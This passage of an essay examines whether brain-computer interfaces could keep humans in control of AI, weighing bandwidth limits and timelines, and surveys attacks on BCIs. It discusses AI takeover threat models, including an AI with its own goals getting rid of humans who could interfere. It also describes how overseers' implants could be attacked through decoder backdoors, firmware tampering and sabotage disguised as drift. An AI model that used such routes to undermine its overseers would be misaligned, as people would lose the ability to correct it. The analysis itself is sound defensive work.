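# Security risks of cognitive augmentation as a way to keep humans in control of AI

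## Brain-computer interfaces and what they can do today

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into signals for a computer; some BCIs also act on the brain. Companies currently build them mainly for people with paralysis. Several of the founders and funders have a larger aim, cognitive augmentation, which means using technology to raise a healthy person's ability to think, perceive or communicate. They hope that a close enough link between brain and machine will let humans keep up with artificial intelligence, as Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, was already arguing in 2017. But an attacker could read, alter or cut such a link. If the person wearing the device is an overseer, someone who must check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, such an attack can also compromise human control of that system.

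### From neuron to cursor and back

The cycle begins with recording. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and a nearby electrode detects the change in voltage. On January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement. The motor cortex is a suitable site because it usually keeps producing movement signals in a paralysed person, even though these no longer reach the muscles.

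Electronics in the implant next amplify the tiny, continuous voltages, measure them many times a second and convert each measurement into a digital value that a computer can use. The implant, about the size of a quarter, then transmits the data wirelessly to a phone or tablet (Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*).

Software called a decoder, usually a machine-learning model, then turns the recorded brain activity into text, movement or commands. To train a decoder, engineers typically ask the user to attempt or imagine known movements while the device records, and the model learns which patterns of activity go with which movement. Given a new pattern, it outputs the most probable movement. This output is an estimate of what the user meant, so it can be wrong even when nobody has interfered. For typing, Neuralink's participants imagine moving their fingers,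 and the software maps each imagined movement to a key on a digital keyboard.

The computer then moves a cursor or displays a letter. The user sees the result and adjusts, much as anyone does with an unfamiliar mouse. This feedback comes through the eyes rather than the implant, and it makes the system usable because the user can see and undo errors.

Some devices also stimulate the brain, which means they act on its activity with electricity, ultrasound, magnetic fields or light. Engineers call this writing to the brain. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would convert images from a camera into electrical pulses and deliver them to the visual cortex. The pulses would produce phosphenes, spots of light that a person can see without working eyes. No one has received the implant yet. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports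 that Musk said on December 3, 2026 that the first human implantation was imminent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Blindsight Breakthrough Device status in 2024, which speeds up its review but is not approval.

One implant has already both recorded from and stimulated a human brain. The German company CorTec implanted its Brain Interchange system in a stroke patient to help him recover movement through stimulation, and the same hardware let him control a computer by thought. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of its kind. The combination matters for security because a device that only records can leak its recordings or pass on a false command, while one that stimulates can also change what the brain is doing.

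### Implants, blood-vessel devices and headsets

How much a BCI can read depends largely on how many sensors it has and how close they are to the neurons. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) divides implants into those that penetrate the cortex, those that rest on its surface and those that sit in the veins of the brain.

Neuralink's N1 penetrates the cortex. It has 1,024 electrodes, according to the website Live in the Future, and they lie close enough to individual neurons to detect them firing. Implanting it requires a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull, and leaves threads in the brain tissue. The N1 is currently used for recording, and Blindsight would be the company's first product for stimulation.

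A surface implant leaves the brain tissue intact, and each electrode records the combined activity of the many neurons beneath it. The Chinese NEO system records from slightly farther away, outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. Surface electrodes can also stimulate the brain, and Live in the Future lists a two-way research system from the University of Southern California and Caltech that uses a clinical grid of about 100 of them.

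Synchron, Neuralink's closest American rival, implants its device without opening the skull. A surgeon passes the Stentrode through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain, where its 16 electrodes record through the vessel wall. The N1 has 64 times as many electrodes, so the Stentrode's signal is coarser. It is good enough for selecting and clicking but less suited to fast typing or speech. In its current trials, the Stentrode records brain activity but does not stimulate the brain.

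Headsets need no surgery. The common kind has electrodes that sit on the scalp, and each one records the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, weakened and blurred by bone and skin. Such a headset can detect broad states such as drowsiness, or help a user choose among a few options on a screen, but it cannot follow single neurons or stimulate the brain. Other equipment can send magnetic pulses or weak currents through the skull, though it generally reaches wide areas of the brain rather than individually chosen cells.

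The start-up Conduit is betting that much more data will overcome part of this limit. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes its method. Conduit records people's brain activity from outside the head while they do things such as writing, and trains a model to predict from the recording a text close in meaning to what the person wrote. The match need not be word for word. The company represents the prediction and the target each as a list of numbers, a vector, and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Bashkansky reports that this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data:

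similarity ≈ a + b · log(hours)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data gives the same gain, so more data keeps helping, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. Bashkansky places the technology in its "GPT-2 era", a reference to OpenAI's 2019 language model, which wrote fluent but unreliable text. Bashkansky describes the hardware only vaguely, so it is hard to tell from Conduit's results what an ordinary headset on sale today could do.

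### How many people have one

Forlini counted only about 26 people using Neuralink's implant in November 2026, up from seven the previous year, and 15 using Synchron's, up from ten. All of them were in trials, and Forlini found no brain implant of this kind on the US market. Deep brain stimulators, which doctors have used against Parkinson's disease for decades, are a different product because they treat symptoms and do not turn thoughts into commands.

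Four days after that article appeared, Neuralink gave a higher figure of "30+ participants", which may include people who no longer use the device. It also announced that the FDA had approved LINK, the company's first pivotal trial in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company bases its application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant itself remains investigational, and the company did not say how many people LINK will enrol or when it will end.

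China has gone further and approved an invasive BCI for commercial use. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that the country's medical regulator registered NEO, made by Neuracle Technology, on March 13, 2026, and that on July 13 a patient at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai became the first person in the world to receive such an implant. A car accident ten years earlier had impaired his hand. NEO decodes his brain signals and drives an external device that helps the hand move.

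Investors are paying for much more than today's devices can do. Neuralink has raised 1.3 billion dollars, more than twice as much as the next-best-funded implant company, and was worth roughly 9.7 billion in 2025. Merge Labs, a research company whose co-founders include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, raised 252 million dollars from investors including OpenAI in its January 2026 seed round, normally a company's first and smallest sale of shares. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), Merge wants to reach "much higher bandwidth" by combining biology, devices and AI. Its AI software would interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals, with products to come later.

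### Present use and forecasts

People in the trials use their implants to operate computers, smartphones and robotic arms, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one medical student uses his for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate research papers, and that participants have typed at 40 words per minute. Neuralink calls this "telepathy", which The Debrief's *Neuralink's first human trials mark one year of control through telepathy* makes clear is a marketing term. The implant lets a person control devices, but it does not let anyone read thoughts or transfer them between people.

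Speech is the newest use. In Neuralink's VOICE trial, the implant turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice he had before his illness, as Myle describes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. University laboratories had already been decoding speech for years. One patient in California has used such a system at home for more than two years. In *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, זרחין (2026) argues that such long-term use is a better test of the technology than a video clip.

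Forecasts go well beyond what today's devices can do. Neuralink's target for the VOICE trial is 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation. Chad Bouton, who heads the BCI company Neuvotion, told Forlini that FDA clearance for an implant might come in three or four years. Matt Angle, chief executive of the implant maker Paradromics, expects devices that detect what a person wants before the person is aware of it, so that a hungry user's BCI could work out what food he wants and perhaps order it. Bashkansky pictures a headband in 2027 that passes the wearer's half-formed thoughts to a coding agent, AI models in 2030 that take in encoded thoughts without first turning them into text, and stimulation that speeds up thinking by 2035.

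All of these people work for companies that gain if the forecasts come true, though that doesn't prove them wrong. Some of the forecasts are much bolder than others. Today's implants mostly decode a movement or word that the user is deliberately trying to produce. Going from 40 to 140 words a minute means doing this faster, but Angle's example requires a different task, detecting a wish that the user has not yet noticed. Every Neuralink user has a severe disability, and success so far has meant restoring an ability lost to illness or injury. The trials were not designed to test whether an implant would make a healthy overseer better at the job.

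### Three aims of security

Security engineers usually judge a system against three aims, and each has a plain meaning for someone with a BCI.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who aren't meant to see it. A man who writes to his wife through an implant expects that only she will read the message. He presumably expects the recordings of his brain activity that the decoder used to produce it to stay private too.

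Integrity means that data and commands stay unaltered. If a patient steers the cursor to "no", the computer should register "no". If the device also stimulates the brain, integrity means that the brain receives exactly the pulses the patient's doctors chose.

Availability means that the system keeps working. A person with ALS who speaks through an implant loses that ability during an outage. Outages can happen without an attacker, and Tu's review of the clinical literature lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on among the problems reported in published studies. Availability can also conflict with confidentiality. Shutting off a speech implant's wireless connection would protect the user's words from eavesdroppers, but it would also prevent the user from speaking through the implant.

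### A keyboard is also a link

None of the three aims is unique to implants. Anyone who types a question to an AI system and reads the answer on a screen already has a two-way channel to it, which someone can spy on, tamper with or shut down. For a healthy person, this channel is not slow compared with an implant, since an ordinary typist manages about 40 words a minute.

How closely an interface connects a person's mind to a computer is a matter of degree, and whether it requires surgery is a poor measure of it. A keyboard sends only the keys that a person presses, and the writer can usually reread a sentence before sending it. An implant that moves a cursor toward a button and waits for a deliberate click is fairly similar to a mouse. The headband in Bashkansky's scene set in 2027 would need no surgery, but it is closer in the sense that matters for oversight because, with automatic sending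 on, it decodes the wearer's thoughts in ten-second chunks and passes them to an AI agent, which starts work on them immediately. In the scene, the agent acts on a passing thought about the next day's lunch while the wearer makes coffee.

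## The argument that linking minds to machines keeps humans in control

Bashkansky does not present that headband as a threat to human control. By 2035, in the same essay, the wearer experiences AI as a sixth sense and an extra limb, and Bashkansky calls this "literally a human-in-the-loop vision of the future". A human is in the loop when a system needs that person's decisions in order to act. Other people who build or fund BCIs have made similar promises for about a decade, mostly in interviews and blog posts and rarely step by step. Written out, the argument has four premises:

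1. Humans lose control of AI partly because they are slower than it is and take in less.
2. A closer link between brain and machine raises people's speed or understanding by enough to matter.
3. The link arrives before humans have lost control.
4. The linked person still decides: outgoing commands match what the person meant, and nothing coming in steers the person.

### What the proponents want

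In interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, blogger Tim Urban's 2017 article on Wait But Why, Musk said he expected AI to far surpass human intelligence. He feared that a small group might then monopolise it or that the AI itself might go rogue. He had tried to warn people, concluded that nobody was listening, and decided to help develop AI in a good direction instead. In a line that Bashkansky quotes, he said that with a tight enough symbiosis, AI "wouldn't be 'other'", because it would be you.

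By 2024 Musk was making the case in terms of bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry per second. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says that an AI communicating at terabits per second would find a person who answers at bits per second "like talking to a tree". Someone may want to make a tree happy and still not know what it wants. Musk thought technology could increase human output by a factor of a thousand to a million, and that this would make it easier to align AI with "collective human will", meaning to make it pursue the goals people want it to pursue. He added that he would not call the idea a panacea or a sure thing.

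Musk also argues that the slower partner might stay in charge. The cortex, the thinking and planning part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, an older part involved in emotion and basic drives. Yet the cortex spends much of its effort satisfying those drives, such as the desire for food and sex. Phones and computers already add a layer that serves both. A very intelligent AI might do the same, with humans as its "source of will".

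Altman argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He wrote that people could merge with machines by plugging electrodes into their brains, or by all becoming very close friends with a chatbot. Dean Ball takes a similar view in *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping its grasp on the world without new technology besides AI, including a faster "fusion of man and machine".

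### Enhancement, merge and aid to alignment

These people want different things. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav collects the arguments on both sides and borrows a useful division from a 2021 post by Robbo: enhancement, merge and aid to alignment.

Enhancement improves the person and leaves the AI system separate. An enhanced overseer might hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, look up a fact during a conversation, or send a colleague a whole mental model instead of explaining it.

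A merge makes the person a working part of the AI system. In one version, the AI presents possible outcomes, the human rates their desirability through the BCI, and the AI pursues the highest-rated one. In another, humans do the long-term planning and the AI handles only the short-term steps. niplav could find no published explanation of how merging would make an unsafe AI safe, and suspects that most proposals would only make interaction faster. People can already rate outcomes and inspect plans with a keyboard, though more slowly. niplav also finds Musk's comparison with the limbic system imperfect, because an AI with its own goals would have a reason to get rid of any human who could interfere with them, while the cortex has no comparable reason to get rid of the limbic system.

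Aid to alignment means using BCIs for AI safety work. They might supply more data about what people value, or let an overseer follow an AI's reasoning in real time and catch a bad step. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns considers the possibility of real-time oversight and faster intervention within five years.

Merging with machines would keep humans in charge of superhuman AI only if all four premises hold in full. A more modest enhancement could still do some good if it came early. Some aids to alignment would only require a device to record brain activity, not to stimulate the brain.

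### A million words a day

People work more slowly than AI, and could lose control of it as a result. Suppose a team of AI agents writes a million words a day in plans, code comments and messages to one another. An overseer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break would get through 120,000 words, or 12 percent, and would miss any problems in the rest.

An implant that doubled the overseer's reading speed with no loss of comprehension would raise the share read from 12 to 24 percent, still leaving about three quarters unread. If the AI team's output then doubled too, the share would fall back to 12 percent. niplav argues more generally that a BCI seems to offer a constant-factor advantage, and that an AI system that becomes twice as fast or as capable cancels a factor of two.

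An overseer would have to read at more than eight times the ordinary speed to get through all the output. This would also be an unusual way to supervise, since managers don't read every email their staff send. The overseer could instead sample the output, or have another AI summarise it at a tenth of the length, which a person could read in under seven hours without an implant. The summary would cover more of the output than doubling the overseer's reading speed would, but the overseer would then depend on the AI that wrote it.

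Slowness is therefore part of the problem, as the premise says, but how large a part depends on why an AI system is escaping control. If the system is trying to help but misunderstands people, a better channel might help it understand. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts even this. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), he argues that an advanced AI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech very well, and that the bottleneck is how fast humans think. If the AI's goals conflict with people's, which is the case Altman worried about, telling it more quickly what they want does not give it a reason to act on it.

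### Ten bits per second

The most direct challenge to the bandwidth argument is an estimate from neuroscience that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The estimate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which reviewed measurements from most of a century.

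Their simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about one bit of new information, so

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

By the same arithmetic, Neuralink's participants have reached about 3 bits per second (40 words a minute), and the company's target of 140 words a minute is about 12 bits per second.

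Musk believes that a typist's fingers are what limit the typist's speed, and Zheng and Meister look for tasks that would show this. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Specifying the arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits. In one record solve, the competitor looked at the cube for roughly 5.5 seconds, which gives a perception rate of 11.8 bits per second, with the hands doing almost nothing. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as solving. If the hands were the bottleneck, solving should take far longer than looking.

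Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner stream of thought that their fingers are too slow to convey. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which feels like having them all at once, but the thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of electrodes, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them.

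In 2024 Musk said that Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. That is 100,000 times the estimated human rate of 10 bits per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39 and reading at 28 to 45. Even at the top of that range, Musk's megabit would be 20,000 times too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a more serious objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's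 Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Those findings are the relevant ones for oversight, because deciding whether to approve an AI's plan is deliberate thinking, and the brain's capacity for controlling movement does not speed it up.

However, Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people using their eyes, hands and voices, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible. Jiang considers its size an open empirical question but doubts that it is large, since a brain that has always had to control a body has had little use for intentions that arrive thousands of times faster than the body can act.

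Jiang also separates three quantities that people often conflate when they discuss bandwidth: how many neural signals a device can record, how many distinct brain states software can extract from them, and how much a person chooses and confirms as a message. The device's capacity can grow a thousandfold while the amount the person communicates barely increases. The early gains are large for someone who cannot speak or type, because the implant bypasses a damaged pathway. After that, the limit is how fast the person forms something to say.

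Implant makers partly accept this point. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics describes a bottleneck of under 50 bits per second across many kinds of task. His company still argues for recording a great deal of data, in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, and is developing an implant that does so. The two positions are compatible because reading a slow intention accurately from noisy brain activity can take a lot of raw signal, just as a good microphone helps even when the speaker talks slowly.

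The best published results so far are slower than ordinary conversation. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of trials, gives the record for a speech implant as 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Another team reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. People type on smartphones at about 36 words a minute and converse at about 160.

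Musk himself gave a reason to doubt that a faster connection would improve human control of AI. He told Fridman that having to squeeze a complex idea into a few words may force people to work out what matters most in it, and that with a higher data rate they would probably become "far more verbose". If an overseer sent an AI a thousand times as much data, most of it might be padding.

### Understanding instead of speed

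The premise allows for gains in understanding as well as speed, but there is less evidence for or against gains in understanding. In Wait But Why's 2017 article, Urban worked out four levels of access to knowledge with the technologist and author Ramez Naam. At the first level, a person asks the internet for a fact by thought and sees the answer as text in their mind. At the second, the person simply knows the answer a second after asking. At the third, the whole internet feels like the person's own memory. At the fourth, the person understands something deeply without having studied it, as if downloading *Moby Dick* could replace reading it. Naam thought all four were possible, but expected the last to take a very long time, if it ever came.

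An overseer would need something close to the last. Seeing a fact as text in the mind's eye is much like reading it on a phone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that screens already bring information from the internet into the brain. To do better, a BCI would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills in the right way, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores any of these. Jiang reaches a similar conclusion about physical skills such as playing the piano, which depend on a particular pair of hands as well as a brain, but leaves open whether a device could one day write facts and concepts directly into the brain.

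### Trials against doublings

Linking minds to machines can help humans keep control of AI only if the technology arrives before they lose it. Several proponents accept this, and some expect the technology to come too late. *We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 post that Shulman was answering, estimates that people will be able to augment their minds in about 15 years but will lose control of AI in about 6, with wide margins of error on both figures. The post presents the nine-year gap as a reason to work harder on BCIs. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, since even a working prototype would probably need that long to get through human testing. Another, who had left a neuroscience PhD on the subject as AI advanced faster than expected, now thought it would be easier to delay AI than to speed up the brain research.

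AI progress has since sped up. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-related tasks. It was around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

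A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Implant trials move more slowly. Nearly three years after Arbaugh's operation, Neuralink had a few dozen participants and had only just received approval for its first pivotal trial in the United States. If clearance takes three more years, the low end of Chad Bouton's estimate, and METR's trend holds throughout, the horizon will double ten times, from 27 hours to roughly 14 years of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long, and a longer time horizon is not the same as an ability to escape control. But clearance would cover an implant for people with severe disabilities, and one that makes a healthy overseer better at the job would have to come later still.

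Musk's forecasts have slipped. In 2017 he told Urban that it would be 8 to 10 years before people with no disability could use BCIs, which would have meant 2025 to 2027. He had chosen implants over genetics because a human takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". In 2018 he told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that symbiosis with AI was probably about a decade away. In 2024 he said the "futuristic cyborg" was 10 to 15 years away, between 2034 and 2039.

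In July 2026, Musk said in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten. He compared their position to that of chimpanzees, which nobody expects to be in charge of humans. By his forecasts, humans would probably lose control by about 2036, near the start of the period in which he expected the cyborgs. He said his outlook had changed because he had found no way to stop AI: "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point".

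Even if enhancements arrived in time, Shulman thinks the available ones could not let people keep up with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, for more than "a few weeks or months". AI research would keep improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same, until a human joined to an AI was, for practical purposes, just an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the plan to building cyborg horses to compete with the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the cars arrived, even with a twenty-year head start.

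When Shulman wrote this in 2023, AI that speeds up AI research was largely a prediction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined it inside a leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate points in the direction Shulman expected, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

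Bashkansky argues that how superhuman the world of 2035 looks depends on how superhuman society decides to make its AIs, and suggests that people may choose to pace themselves rather than race. Slower AI development would give the brain research more time. But much of the human control would then come from the pacing, and the headband would benefit from the extra time.

### Help with early decisions

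Shulman argues that enhancement could still help, but only by improving initial decisions, for example so that the first very capable systems are successfully aligned, and not by keeping humans competitive with those systems afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should be augmenting humans because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they do not regard this as a substitute for halting AI research. On this view, a gain of a few percent could matter a great deal if it reached the right people while their choices still counted.

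This would be a much more modest use of the technology than Musk's, and the objection from constant factors doesn't apply, since nobody has to keep pace with AI for long. It has two difficulties of its own. One is that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), an essay in favour of amplifying human intelligence, discusses this worry because several people had raised it, and niplav sees no guarantee that safety researchers would get better access to BCIs than everyone else in the field.

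BCIs may also be a poor way to make adults smarter. Shulman notes that much of the variation in human cognitive ability arises during early brain development, and an implant comes too late to affect that. Genetic methods could affect it but would take decades, as Musk also recognised. Shulman's most concrete suggestion for BCIs is that American and Chinese leaders might use them to verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AI, which involves no gain in intelligence.

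### Whether the linked person still decides

Even if the device were fast, useful and available early, it would keep humans in control only if the human still gave the orders, and some of the proponents' own examples give reason to doubt that.

In Bashkansky's scene from 2027, the wearer looks at a chart and feels confused by its labels. The decoder combines this vague reaction with information about language and what the wearer might say, and writes a complete instruction to relabel the legend. The AI agent receives the instruction before the wearer has read it. Even if the wearer would have asked for exactly this, the decoder supplied the wording and part of the decision. Jiang argues that decoded brain activity becomes a person's own message only when the person selects, recognises and authorises it, since a word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates without the person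 ever settling on it. Authorising commands keeps them faithful to the wearer's intent, but it happens at roughly the pace of deliberate thought, so it reduces the speed that was the reason for the link.

Machines can also influence the people linked to them. When Altman argued in 2017 that the merge had already begun, his evidence was that phones "control us and tell us what to do when" and that social media feeds determine how people feel. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. The people in these examples are closely linked to machines but not clearly in control.

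A device that stimulates the brain would give an attacker an even more direct route to a person's thoughts. In 2017, Urban worried that a hacker might change someone's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. Shulman thinks it makes little sense to give an untrusted advanced AI read and write access to human brains. As niplav observes, people have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing has prepared the brain for an adversary that acts directly on its neurons.

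Security researchers can use existing devices to start testing the premise that the linked person still decides, by finding out who could access the signals between the brain and the machine. Neuroscientists may take decades to determine how much a link could speed up thought, and the forecasts can only be checked by waiting.

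## Where a brain-computer interface can be attacked

A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could read, alter or disrupt it without permission. A BCI's attack surface includes the implant or headset, the phone that receives the signals, the decoder, the manufacturer's servers and, in some accounts, the user's own brain.

Besides listing a system's weak points, security researchers write down a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who might attack the system, what access they would have, and what they would want. The same implant can be safe under one threat model and unsafe under another. A stranger who spends an hour within radio range may learn nothing from it, while an intelligence agency with a year to prepare and a contact at the factory might take it over.

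Overseers who use brain-computer interfaces need a demanding security standard, because anyone who wants an AI system to do something its overseer would refuse has a motive to interfere with the overseer. Few people gain anything by interfering with a patient who uses an implant to send email.

### Three maps of the attack surface

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) is the oldest of three published maps of attack points. It divides the signal's route from brain to computer into five phases: brain activity, recording, conversion into digital data, decoding and application. Stimulation runs through the same phases in reverse, from the application that requests it to the electrodes that deliver it.

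They list the possible attacks on each phase, the harm each attack could do and the defences against it, and they mark which entries come from earlier studies and which are their own inferences. They found no documented security problems in the conversion phase, so the malware they warn about there is an inference. They add safety as a fourth security aim, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, because a manipulated stimulator can injure its user. They cover only software, so they leave out tampering during manufacture.

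*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) groups attackers by four levels of access, taken from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an international standard for rating security flaws. Physical access means the attacker can handle the device itself. Local access means a direct connection, for example through the phone paired with the implant. Local adjacent access means working from another machine on the same network, and network access means working from anywhere in the world.

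Manufacturers can use the levels to decide which risks to address first. They should start with the local adjacent and network risks if a BCI can join a network, and with the local risks if it has only a local connection. Schroder and colleagues spend little time on physical access because a working implant is inside someone's head, but that reasoning does not apply to a headset left on a desk.

Their threat model describes an average patient, whom low-skilled, opportunistic attackers are most likely to target. They acknowledge that a high-profile person would face more targeted attacks, and that state-backed teams might develop threats outside the model. Someone who oversees a powerful AI system would be high-profile, so the model probably understates the risk to an overseer.

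Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) give the broadest account of these attack points in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*. They add the supply chain, where someone could tamper with a device before its user receives it, and they follow the data as far as cloud servers. They treat the decoder as a target throughout its life, from the training data to later updates. They also count the brain as an attack surface, both because stimulation can injure its tissue and because an attacker could target cognition. In ordinary computer security, an attacker who deceives a person usually wants access to a machine, but Bagley and colleagues point out that an attacker's goal with a BCI may be the person's mind. They suggest that a device able to shift mood or alertness might make its user more trusting without precise control of thoughts.

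Bagley and colleagues' map is the most complete of the three, but it is the hardest to act on because it does not rank the threats. A manufacturer with a limited budget gets more guidance from Schroder's four levels.

All three teams mainly reviewed other people's work, but Madhavapeddy (2026), working with Zahra Tarkhani and others, also ran experiments for *NERVE Attacks*. The team sorted attacks by technique into five kinds, from forged brain signals to backdoors, and found 17 new attacks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model or device, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

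### From the brain to the cloud

Taken together, the maps show what an attacker could expose, alter or stop at each stage.

An attack at the brain itself can expose how the user reacts to the world. Researchers have inferred private facts about volunteers from their responses to selected images. If the device also stimulates the brain, an attacker could alter movement, perception or mood. López Bernal and colleagues gauge the possible harm from the known side effects of deep brain stimulators, which include speech problems, confusion, depression and suicidal thoughts. Stopping the stimulation can also hurt patients, because their symptoms return.

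The electrodes and amplifiers handle the brain signal before it is encrypted. Bagley and colleagues see no direct counterpart to this stage in conventional computing, because a leak here exposes a raw recording of a person's brain activity. An attacker could also feed in false signals, or drown out the real ones with electrical noise so that the device records nothing useful. The skull weakens some of this interference, which gives implants some protection that headsets lack.

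A malicious update to an implant's firmware, the low-level software embedded in the device, could change how the implant behaves. An attacker could also shut the implant down by draining its battery. Some implants have batteries that do not recharge, so restoring power takes an operation. Tampering could also happen before the device is implanted. Bagley and colleagues cite reports that intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment in transit, fitted it with monitoring hardware and resealed the packages.

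Someone nearby could intercept, change or block the data sent wirelessly between a brain-computer interface and a phone or computer. López Bernal and colleagues describe two early cases involving Emotiv's consumer headsets. In one, an outside project broke the headset's encryption. In the other, researchers intercepted and modified the data passing between the headset and a phone.

The phone has the usual risks of phones, including fake apps and malware. A user who keeps the same phone could also spend most of the implant's life connected to a device that no longer gets security updates. Schroder and colleagues give implanted BCIs a working life of 12 to 15 years, whereas some manufacturers of mobile devices, according to Bagley and colleagues, provide security updates for only a couple of years.

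An attacker might extract information from the decoder about the people whose recordings trained it. Altering the decoder, or the signals that reach it, would change what the user appears to want. Slow damage could be hard to notice because brain signals also change naturally with medication, disease and the time of day. Engineers therefore expect a decoder to lose accuracy, and they recalibrate it when it does. Bagley and colleagues warn that engineers might mistake sabotage for this normal drift, since existing detection methods cannot distinguish the two.

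By the time the signal reaches an application, it has become words or commands. This is the easiest form of neural data in the system to read, and so the most useful to a spy. A compromised application could also issue a command that the user never gave, or stop a wheelchair from responding.

Cloud servers hold the recordings of many users, so a single breach can expose all of them. An intruder who compromises the cloud provider bypasses every access control in the BCI company's own software. False records in storage could be used to train later decoders months or years before anyone noticed. Ransomware, which encrypts data or whole systems until the victim pays, could cut off a function that users rely on.

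Schroder and colleagues write that if millions of people used one standard BCI, a single breach could incapacitate the people who run critical infrastructure. This is speculation while so few people have implants. But the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to any organisation that gives all its overseers the same device. A second overseer is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, and is much less likely to do so if one attack reaches both.

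### What a pacemaker has in common with a BCI

Much of this would be true of any connected medical device, so Schroder and colleagues sort seven possible consequences of an attack or fault by whether they are unique to BCIs.

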